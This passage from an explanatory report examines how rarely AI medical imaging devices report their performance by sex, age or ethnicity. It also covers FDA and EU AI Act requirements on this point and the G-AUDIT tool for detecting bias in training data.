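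More recent surveys cover more devices, but their figures are not directly comparable with Lin and colleagues'. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices listed by August 2024, of which 505 had a clinical performance study. They found information on sex subgroups for 28.7% of these 505 devices and on age subgroups for 23.2%. The methods section suggests that these shares, which are far higher than Lin and colleagues' figures, refer to descriptions of the patients and not to the device's performance. Similarly, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 gave patients' race or ethnicity. A summary that gives the share of Black patients in a test may not state how many diagnoses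 the device missed among them.

For many devices, even the intended age range is unclear. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports that only 4.4% of AI devices on the US market are labelled for children, and that nearly 60% of the official statements of intended use don't mention age.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no published performance by age, sex or ethnicity for any product approved in Japan. But three products, 15% of those reviewed, had separate results for different makes of scanner. One lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

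### Evidence from trials and clinical use

Most of these results come from stored images. Prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow them, come closer to clinical use. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial, including 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis. Five covered sex, four covered age and three covered race or ethnicity. The search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it would have missed any trial not mentioned there.

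They also describe the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals installed without such evidence. The model, which uses patient records but not images, missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. These overall figures don't show whether some groups fared worse than others.

These surveys don't establish how often anyone has measured subgroup performance, either before or during clinical use, for models that combine images with tabular data. Walston and colleagues group their studies by organ and type of scan, and Abulibdeh and colleagues group devices by medical specialty, so a product that reads only a radiograph falls into the same category as one that also uses the patient's age and blood tests.

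In their review of multimodal diagnosis, Nawaz and colleagues write that multimodal systems have shown promise in making care fairer because they can take in more of a patient's circumstances. The review required studies to report a performance measure such as AUROC and compare the combined model with a simpler one, but did not require them to report subgroup results. Studies chosen this way can show whether fusion improves average accuracy, but they offer weak support for a claim about fairness, and the paired experiments described earlier gave mixed results.

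Aziz and colleagues list robustness across demographic groups among the things to check before a model enters clinical use. One of their examples is a model for coronary artery disease that combined CT scans of the heart's arteries with electrocardiograms, laboratory results and other clinical data. Its AUROC was 0.89 on patients from the original source and 0.83 on patients from elsewhere. Whether the drop was similar for everyone or mostly affected one group cannot be determined from these overall values.

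### What a missing result can hide

Walston and colleagues use a simple formula to show how much an average can conceal. If every missed case belonged to one group, that group's sensitivity would be

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share of patients

In the studies of Lunit Insight CXR, average sensitivity was 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. Sensitivity among women could therefore be as low as 66% if the product found every case among men. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, sensitivity could be as low as zero if overall sensitivity is 86% or less. These calculations use each group's share of all patients. They should use its share of patients with the disease, which differs if the disease is more common in one group.

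These are arithmetical limits, and Walston and colleagues do not suggest that any product performs so badly. The same average of 84% also fits a product with equal sensitivity in men and women, so readers cannot tell whether a gap exists when nobody has reported one.

The published results may not be typical either. Researchers may include a subgroup table because they suspect a problem, or because they looked for one and found nothing serious. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review of US evidence, found that several imaging systems performed differently across racial and ethnic groups. Such a review can only include systems with published results by race, so it cannot show what share of all products has a gap.

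Publishing the missing numbers would not always show whether performance differs between subgroups, because many test sets are too small. Walston and colleagues calculated that estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 139 patients with the disease in each group. They applied this kind of calculation to 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis detectors, and 14 probably had too few patients to compare men and women. Even with 139 sick patients of each sex, a difference in sensitivity would have to exceed about 7 percentage points to be statistically significant.

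Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the FDA has monitoring channels that are not public, so a lack of published results does not necessarily mean poor oversight. But a hospital choosing between two products cannot use evidence that only the regulator has seen.

### What guidelines and laws ask for

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for papers about clinical prediction models, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups, and describe anything they did to make the model fairer. The guideline has no legal force. Walston and colleagues recommend following it and other current reporting standards. Where a hospital's own records lack demographic data, they suggest also testing the product on a benchmark dataset with enough patients in each group.

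In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Lin and colleagues note that the procedure does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. A maker can therefore get a device cleared by comparing it with an older product that nobody tested by subgroup.

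The FDA has addressed subgroups mainly through recommendations, and its guidance is not legally binding. According to OPEN MINDS, a trade publisher, the agency issued principles in 2021 that encourage manufacturers to use representative data. Guidance from 2025 suggests that manufacturers report demographic data or explain why the data are missing. MedDeviceGuide, an industry website, says the FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life recommends analyzing performance by subgroup.

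In the European Union, makers of medical AI must already comply with the Medical Devices Regulation, and the AI Act will add duties. A medical AI system counts as high-risk under the AI Act if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must state how the system performs for specific groups of people.

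These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the new date covers AI embedded in medical devices. For stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education, the new date is 2 December 2027.

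Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may make subgroup testing easier, because makers need patients' ethnicity, which is sensitive personal data, to compare ethnic groups. However, makers still lack most of the technical standards that would explain how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

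The duties could also change before 2028. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed applying the AI requirements only through the device rules, but the final compromise kept both sets of rules. The Commission can now limit particular AI Act requirements where the device rules already impose equivalent ones. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Parliament's public health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

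### Checking the training data for bias

Developers can look for likely causes of a gap before they train a model. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing), a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built for this purpose. It scores each attribute on utility, which is how much the attribute helps to predict the diagnosis, and detectability, which is how easily a model can recognise it in the data. A model is likely to use an attribute that scores high on both as a shortcut.

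The Jerusalem Post gives the example of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. Doctors at the cancer clinic often place a ruler beside a tumour to track its growth, so a ruler in the picture helps predict cancer and is easy to see. A model trained on these photographs may learn to rely on the ruler and then do worse on patients who send a smartphone picture without one.

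The researchers tested G-AUDIT on a set of images and on health record texts used to study stigmatising language by doctors. In the images, the attributes with the highest risk of causing bias were image height, image width and year of collection. In the texts, it was the doctor's clinical specialty, which posed a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An audit of demographic attributes alone would have missed these four attributes.

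Neither test paired images with tabular data. The columns of the patient record are fully detectable in a fused model, so by G-AUDIT's logic the risk would depend mostly on how strongly each column predicts the diagnosis in the training data. G-AUDIT examines the data before any model exists, so developers would still have to test the finished model in each group.
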